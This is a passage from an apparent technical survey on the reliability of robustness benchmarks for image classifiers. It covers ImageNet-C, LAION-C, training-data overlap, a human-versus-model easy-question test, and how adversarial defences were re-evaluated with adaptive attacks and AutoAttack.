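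Mintun and colleagues offer an explanation for the conflict. Robustness to synthetic corruptions should carry over to real ones that look similar, but probably won't otherwise, so two groups using different real pictures can easily get different answers. This fits the evidence quite well. Synthetic blur resembles real blur, but the pictures in the new ImageNet test set are not corrupted, so noise and blur augmentations don't resemble anything in them. French shopfronts differ from American ones in their architecture, which these augmentations don't imitate either.

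They did not test the explanation on real photographs. Doing so would take some extra work, because their feature space represents a transform by comparing each picture before and after the transform is applied, and a blurry photograph from Flickr has no sharp original.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found a similar result for semantic segmentation, in which a system labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Systems' scores under ImageNet-C's corruptions correlated very strongly with their scores on ACDC, a collection of real driving scenes. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which includes the same analysis, notes that ACDC's conditions include night, snow and fog, which some of the synthetic corruptions imitate directly. Mintun and colleagues would expect a good match in that case. However, the correlation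 is between raw scores, so part of it may come from some systems being better at everything, which is the problem that effective robustness was designed to remove.

### Splitting the corruptions themselves

Mintun and colleagues propose treating corruption robustness as a learning problem in which the augmentations are the training examples and the corruptions are the test examples. The data set is then tiny. A typical augmentation scheme has about 10 basic operations, and ImageNet-C has only 15 test examples, even though it contains millions of images. With so little data, ordinary practice would call for a validation set for development and a separate test set for the final score. So the corruptions should be split into two dissimilar groups, and developers should see only one of them until they have finished.

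Mintun and colleagues say the four extra corruptions that came with ImageNet-C won't work as a validation set because they are too similar to the 15 main corruptions. For example, a developer who tunes on speckle noise is also tuning for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, as the 6.1 points above suggest.

The proposal has not become standard practice. Papers also differ in whether they count the extra four corruptions as part of ImageNet-C. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) and *SwordBench* both describe it as a set of 19 corruptions, while others, such as *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026), use the original 15. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, count 19 and average the results with those on ImageNet-C-bar and a set of naturally difficult photographs into a single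 robustness score. This average can hide the difference between the old and new corruptions that ImageNet-C-bar was built to reveal.

*BIRD* (2025), which describes a way to pass robustness from a teacher network to a student, does separate training corruptions from test corruptions, but it splits them in the way Mintun and colleagues warned against. The teachers train on the standard 15 corruptions, and the final test of the students uses the extra four. A good result shows that robustness passes to the student and extends to corruptions similar to those used in training, but not the broader robustness that "held-out" might suggest.

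Several papers use ImageNet-C-bar or its smaller versions as an additional test, which is probably the proposal's main legacy. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports results on both the old and the new corruptions, and excludes from its noise augmentation any type of noise that appears in the test sets. This is the old rule about exact matches, but relying on it is less risky with a second test set. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) validates on clean images and uses the corruptions only in the final test. This prevents tuning on the corruptions, but an augmentation could still resemble them.

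*Uniformity First* (2025) comes closest to properly separating the corruptions used for tuning from those used for testing. It presents a method that adapts a vision-language model to corrupted images as they arrive. The method's settings were tuned on four of ImageNet-C's corruptions (brightness, defocus blur, elastic stretching and Gaussian noise) and kept the same for the other 11. Those 11 include shot noise and three more kinds of blur, so they are a weak test of performance on new corruptions. The paper also uses the 10 corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar, which are a better test. But these have been public since 2021, and a model trained on images from across the web may already have been trained on many kinds of corruption. This problem motivated *LAION-C* (2025).

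## LAION-C and models that have already seen the test corruptions

A corruption counts as held out only if the training data lacks it. When Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2019, researchers could mostly assume this, because the usual training set was ImageNet's 1.3 million curated photographs. Many newer models learn from collections such as LAION, hundreds of millions of captioned pictures that a program gathered from the web. The web is full of shaky, grainy and badly compressed pictures, so a network trained on them has already seen corruptions like those in ImageNet-C, even if its developers have never heard of the benchmark.

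A benchmark no longer tests how models handle unfamiliar corruptions once training data has grown to include them. This is not really a Goodhart effect, since it can happen without anyone optimising for the score. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues argue that it has happened to ImageNet-C, and they propose a replacement with much stranger distortions.

They have three kinds of evidence. First, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found matching pictures for all four groups of corruptions. This shows that LAION contains such pictures, but not how many.

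Second, scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off. The average accuracy of the models Li and colleagues tested stayed near or above 60% even at the highest severity, while on LAION-C it fell steeply. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because a test can be hard without being new. Li and colleagues picked their distortions partly because models struggled with them and, unlike Mintun and colleagues, did not match the new distortions to the old ones in difficulty.

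The third kind of evidence is a distance between collections of pictures, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those lists for two collections:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The FID from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C, so LAION-C is less like LAION as a whole. But the FID mostly measures overall similarity, and a few close examples can be enough to prepare a network for a corruption, as Mintun and colleagues found with impulse noise. Photo mosaics and glitch art exist on the web too, and LAION could contain a few thousand of them even with an FID of 70.

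### How much of a high score comes from overlap

Even if overlap exists, it may explain very little of a model's score. Researchers can test this by removing the overlapping pictures from the training data, retraining the model and measuring how the score changes. Two studies did this with CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, and reached rather different conclusions.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, worked with tests such as ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's objects. They removed the 8.3 million training pictures, out of 201 million, that were closer to a test drawing than anything in ImageNet's own training set. Accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the 14% or so expected of a network trained on ImageNet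 with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. Near-copies of the test pictures were evidently not the main reason for CLIP's success.

But a model can learn to recognize a test drawing from millions of other drawings, even if none is a near-copy. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell natural photographs from renditions such as drawings and paintings, and found that at least 6% of the pictures left after the 2023 pruning were renditions. They then compared a CLIP trained on 57 million natural photographs with one trained on 57 million pictures chosen at random from LAION. The two scored nearly the same on ordinary photographs, at 36.9% and 37.6%, but on renditions the model trained only on photographs scored 22.0% and the other 40.7%.

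The second result is better evidence on this question because that study removed the whole style from the training data, not just the closest examples. It suggests that nearly half of CLIP's accuracy on renditions came from training on renditions. Neither study tested blur or noise, though, so they support the case against ImageNet-C only by analogy. A direct test would retrain a model without blurred, noisy or compressed pictures, which would be difficult because so many pictures on the web are compressed as JPEGs.

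### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues wanted distortions too exotic to turn up often even in a web-sized collection:

- Mosaic cuts the picture into a grid and replaces each tile with another photograph of about the same average colour. The grid goes from 4 tiles a side to 28.
- Glitched slides rectangular regions sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments, each in the average colour of the area it covers.
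- Geometric Shapes scatters 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars over the picture.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14-by-14 grid.

They are not all brand new. Glitched and Geometric Shapes resemble the Glitch and Kaleidoscope attacks in ImageNet-UA.

Li and colleagues gave each distortion five intensity levels, tuned so that accuracy falls from nearly perfect to chance. At the top level, either people or a mid-sized vision transformer does no better than guessing. Stickers and Geometric Shapes hide more than 60% of the object even at their lowest levels, and over 90% at their highest.

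People in a laboratory cannot choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Li and colleagues grouped many of them into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat, chair and tool. They removed pictures that plausibly belonged to two of these classes and kept 273 per class. Applying six distortions at five levels each produced 131,040 test pictures. Random guessing gets about 6% right.

### Models against people

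Li and colleagues tested 58 models, from old networks trained only on ImageNet to large ones pretrained on web collections. They also tested 19 students in a darkened cabin. The students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and could earn a small bonus for doing well. Each student sorted 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, had the highest overall score. The last two columns show ViT-Huge, pretrained on LAION, before and after Li and colleagues trained it on LAION-C's distortions.

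| Distortion | EVA-G | Best person | Average person | GPT-4o | ViT-Huge | ViT-Huge, trained on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% | 42.8% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 53.6% | 55.3% | 43.6% | 45.4% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 70.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% | 65.1% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 97.2% | 63.4% | 53.1% | 80.1% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
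| Geometric Shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% | 54.2% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% | 36.5% | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mean | 67.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% | 54.1% | 57.3% | 87.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers, although people were far ahead a few years earlier. The mean scores clearly support this, but the results vary by distortion. EVA-G scores below the best person on the first three distortions and far above on the other three. A second EVA network did better than EVA-G on Vertical Lines and Glitched, beating the best person by 3 points on one and nearly tying on the other, but no network in the published table reached the best person's score on Mosaic.

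The human baseline also has limits. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the 55.2% is not any one person's score. It combines the best scores from groups of about six people. The students also had limited time. With a minute per picture, a student might well do better on the mosaics, though probably not on an object that is 90% covered.

Models and people also got different pictures wrong. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

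$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is how often that would happen by chance. If each is right 60% of the time, chance alone gives 52% agreement, so an observed agreement of 66% would make $\kappa$ about 0.29. For real models, $\kappa$ stayed below 0.5. Li and colleagues suspect that some models recognise a covered object from the bits of background visible between the stickers. This can improve a model's score on the benchmark, but it would fail if the background were misleading.

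Models trained on web images kept their advantage on LAION-C, which suggests that it doesn't come only from familiarity with blur and noise. In the table of results, the six ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet scored between 19% and 33%, and the four pretrained on LAION scored between 36% and 57%. The web-trained networks are mostly bigger and have other advantages, so their training data can't account for the whole gap. Still, they seem to have learned something that carries over to distortions they had probably never seen.

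LAION-C may also test some networks on a corruption that resembles their training. The EVA networks learned by masked image modelling, which hides part of each picture and has the network fill it in. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps with covered objects, and the two EVA networks scored 53% and 41% on Stickers, against at most 25% for networks pretrained with CLIP's method. Hiding patches of a picture is a lot like pasting stickers on it. Mintun and colleagues found a similar resemblance between augmentations and corruptions, though here it comes from the training method.

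### Whether the test can be solved

A low score on LAION-C would mean little if the distortions had removed the information needed to recognise the object. To check whether they had, Li and colleagues trained ViT-Huge on 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions. Its mean accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, and its accuracy on the strongest Vertical Lines rose from 19% to 90%. So there is usually enough information left to name the object, at least for a network trained on these distortions. The clear exception is the strongest Stickers, where the network got only 14% right even after training. The paper's tables give inconsistent results for ViT-Huge on Stickers and Geometric Shapes before this training, so small differences on those two distortions are not very reliable.

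The experiment also shows how easily a developer could ruin the benchmark. Training on the six distortions would add 30 points to a model's score and barely change its accuracy on clean pictures. Li and colleagues ask people not to do this, but the pictures and the code that makes them are public. *Back to Source* (2026) already uses the code to test a method that adapts a model to new conditions as it runs. That use is legitimate, but mosaics are no longer unfamiliar to a model that adapts to them during the test.

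### What exotic distortions say about deployment

One LAION-C distortion turns an image into a mosaic of other photographs, which no camera does. Such distortions are new to web-trained models because they hardly ever occur. Li and colleagues defend the benchmark as "a proxy for unseen challenges", even though the rarity of its distortions seems like a good reason not to care about them. A deployed system will sooner or later meet something its training did not include, and the only way to test for that in advance is to show it something unfamiliar.

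The reply works only if coping with unfamiliar images is a fairly general ability, and the evidence for that is mixed. Li and colleagues compared how 40 models ranked on ImageNet-C and LAION-C and found a Kendall correlation of 0.66, which means that about five in six pairs of models came in the same order on both tests. That suggests a good deal of shared ability, although some of the agreement may only reflect that better classifiers do better at everything. The results on individual distortions are less encouraging, since one CLIP-trained network had the highest score in the table on Luminance Checkerboard, 98.6%, but got 22.4% on Stickers. Nobody has shown that LAION-C predicts failures in actual use better than a test made of fog and blur does.

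For someone deploying a model, it doesn't matter if the model handles fog because it trained on a million foggy photographs. ImageNet-C can still show whether models cope with corruptions such as blur, even though it no longer tests whether they can cope with unfamiliar ones.

Ordinary corruptions give some information about which pictures will fail under physical conditions. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, applied nine synthetic corruptions to pictures that 44 classifiers had got right, and used the results to predict which pictures would fail when photographed again from a screen or a print. Under mild conditions, the fifth of the pictures ranked riskiest contained 67% of the failures from screens and 45% of those from prints, compared with 58% and 36% when the pictures were ranked by the classifier's confidence on the clean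 version. The improvement is modest, and it doesn't help a buyer choose between models. There is no comparable result for LAION-C.

### Newer models and easier questions

GPT-4o scored 54.1% on LAION-C and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%, both above the average person. Both models are long out of date, and LAION-C scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. The closest results use more familiar corruptions. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models that handle text, pictures and sound, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Heavy noise lowered scores by an average of 11.6 points for the six proprietary models and 11.3 for the eight open ones, even though noise is surely common in their training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to improve under five of the visual corruptions, which fits the doubt that *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) raises about whether stronger corruptions are always harder.

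The most informative recent test uses no corruptions at all. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. They put every question to 18 models six times. If a model answers question $j$ correctly $c_j$ times out of six, its score for the family is

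$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\bigg/\binom{6}{4}$$

The family score is the chance that four randomly picked tries at each question in the family are all correct, which means 16 correct answers out of 16. This is a harsh measure, since a model that makes one mistake in the 24 tries has a single-try accuracy of 96% but a family score of 33%.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their family scores averaged 86%. The gap between the two scores was much larger for lower-ranked models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on family score.

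Some of this is just arithmetic, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge, but the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, did better than the arithmetic predicts. At 97.8% accuracy per try, it would have got all 16 tries right about 70% of the time if its mistakes had been random. It did so 92.4% of the time, because most of its mistakes were repeated failures on the same few questions. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but there were hardly any mistakes on the other three. A benchmark that included only one of those three would have missed the problem.

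These error rates do not represent everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from a panel of earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. They also dropped one variant per family, often the one that models found easiest. All but two of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so the researchers did not choose questions based on the leading models' failures, but newer models may well share the weaknesses of older ones.

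The human baseline has the opposite bias. Four people tried each original question, and Kelly and colleagues removed those that fewer than three of them solved. People answered 90.8% of the remaining questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated attempts at the same question, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. People might not do better, since they make mistakes when copying out letters or doing arithmetic without a calculator.

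The models and people differed more clearly in the kind of mistake they made. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, usually by miscounting or getting a position or direction wrong, while people were most accurate on the visual questions. More reasoning didn't help the models much with the visual questions either. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high added 42 points to its family score on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only 3 on vision.

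Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of the questions and withheld the other 432 so that the test would stay useful for longer. This should stop companies from training on the withheld questions, but it can't stop them from training on similar ones. The categories are based on embarrassing failures that people had posted on X and Reddit, where anyone collecting training data can find them.

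## Image defences tested against weak or fixed attacks

A corruption benchmark can miss corruptions that aren't on its list, but it reliably measures robustness to the ones that are, because testers simply apply each one and count the mistakes. When testing against an opponent, testers have to search for the mistakes, and a poor search makes a weak defence look strong. This is the search gap, and it can be large for image classifiers. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers repeatedly re-attacked published defences that had respectable scores, using the same threat model, and reduced many of those scores to nearly zero.

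### Projected gradient descent

The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), the shift-and-pull-back attack from the CIFAR-10 example. Mądry and colleagues used it both to train their network and to test it. It starts from a random picture $x_0$ in $B$, the set of permitted pictures around the original, and often runs for hundreds of rounds. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give a general formula for each round, which for a limit of 8 brightness steps per colour value becomes:

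$$x_{i+1}=\text{Proj}_B\big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_{x_i}L(x_i,y))\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the sign of its gradient shows whether to raise or lower each colour value, and $\alpha$ is the size of the move. The projection, $\text{Proj}_B$, moves any value that has passed the limit back to it. If a red value starts at 100 and $\alpha$ is 2, four rounds can take it to 108. If the gradient still points upwards, the projection keeps the value at 108.

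PGD uses only the slope of the loss at the current image, so it stops where the loss is flat, even if the loss is much higher elsewhere. Running more rounds doesn't necessarily help. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the loss usually levels off after a few rounds, so the number of rounds is a poor guide to an attack's strength.

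### How a defence can hide its failures

It takes very little to cause gradient masking, which leaves a classifier's bad inputs in place but hides them from PGD. A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities $p_i$. PGD usually tries to raise the loss $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, and the gradient of that loss is

$$(p_y-1)\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla z_i$$

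Multiplying every logit by 1,000 doesn't change the classifier's predictions, because the classes stay in the same order. But it pushes $p_y$ so close to 1, and the other probabilities so close to 0, that the computer rounds the whole gradient to zero.

Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model that classified 81.3% of unmodified images correctly. With the usual loss, an improved version of PGD lowered that accuracy only to 79.7%. With a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, a similar search lowered it to 44.5%. The model's designers had not overestimated its robustness, since their own paper reported 43.2%, but anyone who tested it with ordinary PGD would have thought it almost invulnerable.

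Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways a defence's design can spoil the gradient, and found a way around each.

Some defences contain a step whose gradient is missing or wrong. Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slightly brighter pixel usually gets the same string, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can run the picture through the real defence but compute the gradient as if the encoding changed smoothly with brightness. This gradient is slightly wrong, but it is good enough to guide the attack over many rounds.

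Other defences use randomness. One resizes and pads each picture by a random amount before classifying it, so the gradient for one random draw can mislead the attacker about the next. An attacker can overcome this by averaging the gradient over many draws. The defence's designers had dismissed an attack over a larger range of random draws as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues' averaging attack reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

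A long loop of calculations can also make gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. PixelDefend has such a loop, in which a generative model slightly adjusts each picture to make it more typical of the training data before it reaches the classifier. The attacker can again replace the loop with something simpler when computing the gradient. If a defence returns nearly the same picture, it is often enough to compute the gradient as if the defence did nothing.

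Gradient masking tends to show up in a paper's own results. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it, an attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single big step, and an attacker who can change the image without limit should always succeed. Athalye and colleagues treat any exception as a warning sign. They also treat it as a warning sign if random guessing finds failures the gradient attack missed, or if the attack's success rate doesn't rise when larger changes are allowed.

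### The 2018 retests

Uesato and colleagues retested five defences. Where gradients didn't help, they used SPSA, which randomly nudges every colour value up or down, then nudges each one the opposite way, and estimates the slope from the difference in loss. Each colour value could change by at most 8 steps for CIFAR-10 and 2 steps for ImageNet.

| Defence | Pictures | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
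|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | under 10% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | under 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | just under 47% |

The guided denoiser, probably the most embarrassing case, cleans each picture with a neural network before classification. It had won a competition at the NIPS conference against more than 100 attacks whose makers didn't know which defence they would face. Its designers had also run what they considered a full-access test, but they used pictures that fooled the classifier without the denoiser. The problem was that nobody had attacked the whole system. The denoiser has usable gradients, so ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together was enough to bring accuracy down to 0%.

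Uesato and colleagues also tested a detector that flags a picture as an attack if a generative model assigns it too low a probability. It caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate. It caught none of the attacks that were also designed to raise the picture's probability under that model.

Adversarial training held up under SPSA. The network scored 51%, compared with 47% under PGD, so SPSA was the weaker attack here. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of pictures. Uesato and colleagues call this "far from conclusive", but it is some evidence that PGD was finding most of the failures.

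They had chosen the other four defences because they expected them to be hiding failures, so the results are a good test of their reasoning but can't show how common the problem was. Athalye and colleagues provide better evidence on that, because they covered nearly all of one conference's defences for a year. They retested nine methods from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose papers claimed without proof that they withstood an attacker with full access. Seven relied on spoiled gradients. Six of these kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55%. The other two were adversarial training, which kept 47%, and a variant of it whose designers had claimed much less. The two groups tested PixelDefend by different methods and found similar accuracy, under 10% and 9%.

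Thermometer encoding is the clearest Goodhart effect among these defences. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, used the same specially adapted attack for training and testing, and reported 80% accuracy. The stronger attack lowered this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves on its own. The original paper already contained a warning sign. Images made to fool a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, and an effective full-access attack should have lowered it at least that far.

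Mądry and colleagues had also trained their network against the attack they tested it with, and its score barely fell. Training against the test attack does little to inflate the score when that attack finds nearly every failure, but can inflate it a lot when the attack finds few of them.

### Thirteen more defences in 2020

The obvious remedy was to require adaptive attacks, which researchers design against the specific defence under test. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers included one in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To test whether this had solved the problem, they picked 13 defences that each illustrated a different idea, all from three leading conferences, and studied each defence's paper and code before building an attack.

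Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences, and cut most of them to the accuracy of an undefended network. They shared their results with the defences' designers. The designers of 12 defences replied, and all agreed that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences for variety, so their result doesn't estimate what share of defences in general would have failed. But they fixed the list in advance and reported every result, so they didn't leave out defences that survived.

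The new attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was to choose a loss that doesn't track the attack's success, so that even maximising it perfectly might not cause a misclassification. Several defences also included adversarial training but were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

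One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the picture changes which outputs survive, so the predictions change abruptly and the gradient is useless. It's odd that its designers still considered this a defence two years after the 2018 retests, but the 52.4% score they reported had supported that view.

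### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. In the same year, Croce and Hein tried to automate as much of the testing as possible. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- A version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress slows, and resumes from the best picture found so far.
- The same search with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
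- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake.
- Square Attack, which tries up to 5,000 random changes and never uses a gradient.

The loss in the second attack derives from the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Write $u$, $v$ and $w$ for the highest, second-highest and third-highest logits. As long as the classifier still gets the picture right, the ratio is

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{u-v}{u-w}$$

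Raising this loss to zero makes the runner-up class's logit equal to the correct class's. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 scales the fraction's numerator and denominator equally, so it can't flatten this loss as it does the usual one.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each picture and counts a failure if any of them fools the model. It has no settings for the tester to choose. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models from recent papers, excluding defences with random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the reported figure was 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's and came from a test that restarted PGD 180 times.

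Results depended heavily on the mix of attacks. One model scored 89.5% under the first attack and 0% under the second. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB found no failures, while Square Attack alone lowered accuracy to 20.4% and the four attacks together lowered it to 18.5%. The automatic test therefore found failures that the designers' own adaptive attack had missed. It did the same for ME-Net, another of the 13, whose accuracy fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

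AutoAttack also changed the ranking of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested with a limit of exactly 8 steps. The two highest reported scores, 68.7% and 66.9%, fell to 36.5% and 26.9%, both below the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' original network. The third-place model, at 62.5%, lost only 3 points and moved to first. This looks like extremal Goodhart, since picking the highest reported scores mostly picked models whose failures the original tests had missed. But that doesn't fully explain the drops, because some models with low reported scores fell sharply too.

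High accuracy on untouched pictures was a warning sign that people could have noticed without a new attack. All six of those models that got more than 90% of untouched pictures right lost at least 15 points. As *VanillaBench* recounts, researchers had already argued on theoretical grounds that robustness unavoidably reduces ordinary accuracy, so a defence that seemed to have both deserved extra suspicion.

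AutoAttack became the basis of *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard that tests every entry the same way. By the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covered more than 120 models and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known estimate of its accuracy under attack. The second figure matters because a defence that withstands AutoAttack can still be vulnerable to an attack designed specifically for it. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test.

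### What the leaderboard keeps fixed

With a common test, designers could no longer choose a weak attack for their own defence. But the test still fixes how to measure the size of a change, how large a change to allow, and which attacks to run.

A norm measures the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm, used for the 8-step limit, is the largest change to any one colour value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the two pictures, the $\ell_1$ norm adds up all the changes, and the $\ell_0$ norm counts how many values or pixels changed. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 defences under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$. *Adversarial Frontiers* tested 30 robust models under all four norms. The CIFAR-10 model that did best under $\ell_\infty$ kept 66.5% accuracy against AutoAttack at the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit but only 9.1% at the usual $\ell_1$ limit. Its designers had trained it for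 $\ell_\infty$ and claimed no robustness under other norms, so this is a coverage gap.

It is less clear how much the size of the change matters. *Adversarial Frontiers* ranked the models at ten sizes and found that 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under $\ell_2$, while all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two under $\ell_\infty$. Some movement is inevitable, because with very small changes the ranking is nearly the same as the ranking on untouched pictures. A single size is a poor summary of a model, but the $\ell_\infty$ ranking seems fairly stable for larger changes. Under that norm, which researchers use most, the paper found only one pair of models that swapped places at sizes above the standard limit.

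As for the list of attacks, AttackBench, the benchmark in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, gets around the unknown worst case by comparing each attack with the best result from a whole pool. For every picture, the testers record the smallest change with which any attack in the pool fooled the model. From this they draw a curve of how many pictures the model still gets right as the permitted change grows. *Adversarial Frontiers* gives the optimality of an attack $a$ as

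$$\frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_{\min}-A_a}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_{\min}-A_*}$$

where $\rho_0$ is the model's accuracy on untouched pictures, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the size at which the pool's combined curve reaches zero, $A_*$ is the area under that curve, and $A_a$ is the area under the attack's own curve. If $\rho_0$ is 0.9 and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is 10, the first term is 9. With areas of 3 for the pool and 4 for the attack, the optimality is 5/6, or 83%.

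AttackBench tested 102 attacks on nine networks. The self-adjusting PGD attack from AutoAttack had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one code library but 26% in another, because the implementations differed in details such as the choice of loss and the number of restarts. A paper that names a strong attack can therefore be reporting results from a weak implementation of it.

AutoAttack seems to miss only a small share of the failures that a wider search can find on the models in *Adversarial Frontiers*. The researchers tested new combinations of attacks on 13 models that they had not used to choose the combinations. At the standard limits, the largest combination found on average 1.5 points more failures than AutoAttack under $\ell_2$ and 0.6 more under $\ell_1$, but 0.2 fewer under $\ell_\infty$. The researchers warn that their pool of attacks can't properly test defences that hide gradients,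 because every attack in it uses them.

Such defences still appear. *Auto-ART* describes research from 2025 which found that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings. Other work from that year found that defences which clean images with a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator, collapsed once attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled the defences' randomness enough times, much as PixelDefend had in 2018.

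### Looking for the weakest pictures

Robust accuracy is also an average over pictures, so a network with 50% robust accuracy may resist large changes to some pictures and almost none to others. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, try to expose the weakest cases by planting them as "canaries". They pick training pictures that seem easy to push into another class and change each one's label to the most likely wrong answer. After training a defence on the altered data, they check which canaries the network has learned to mislabel, then use PGD to see whether a permitted change restores the original label.

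With 1% of the training pictures relabelled, ordinary attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time against a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. The canary attack succeeded on 91.1% of the canaries that the network had learned, and needed no more than half the permitted change for 61% of them. Two other forms of adversarial training, MART and TRADES, had similar robust accuracy, but the canary attack succeeded on 88.6% of learned canaries with MART and 64.3% with TRADES.

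Jung and Szyller conclude that standard tests miss systematic weaknesses, but their comparison supports this less well than it seems. An ordinary attack pushes a correctly classified picture towards a wrong answer, whereas the canary attack pushes a deliberately mislabelled picture back towards the right one. That is presumably easier, since the network has learned what a truck looks like from thousands of correctly labelled pictures. In a check reported in the paper's appendix, Jung and Szyller chose the pictures at random but still gave them the most likely wrong label, and PGD recovered 85.1% of the learned canaries, only 6 points fewer. Most of the high recovery rate therefore seems to come from the relabelling rather than from finding unusually weak pictures. However, the check covers only about 67 pictures, because the network had learned just 13.4% of the random canaries.

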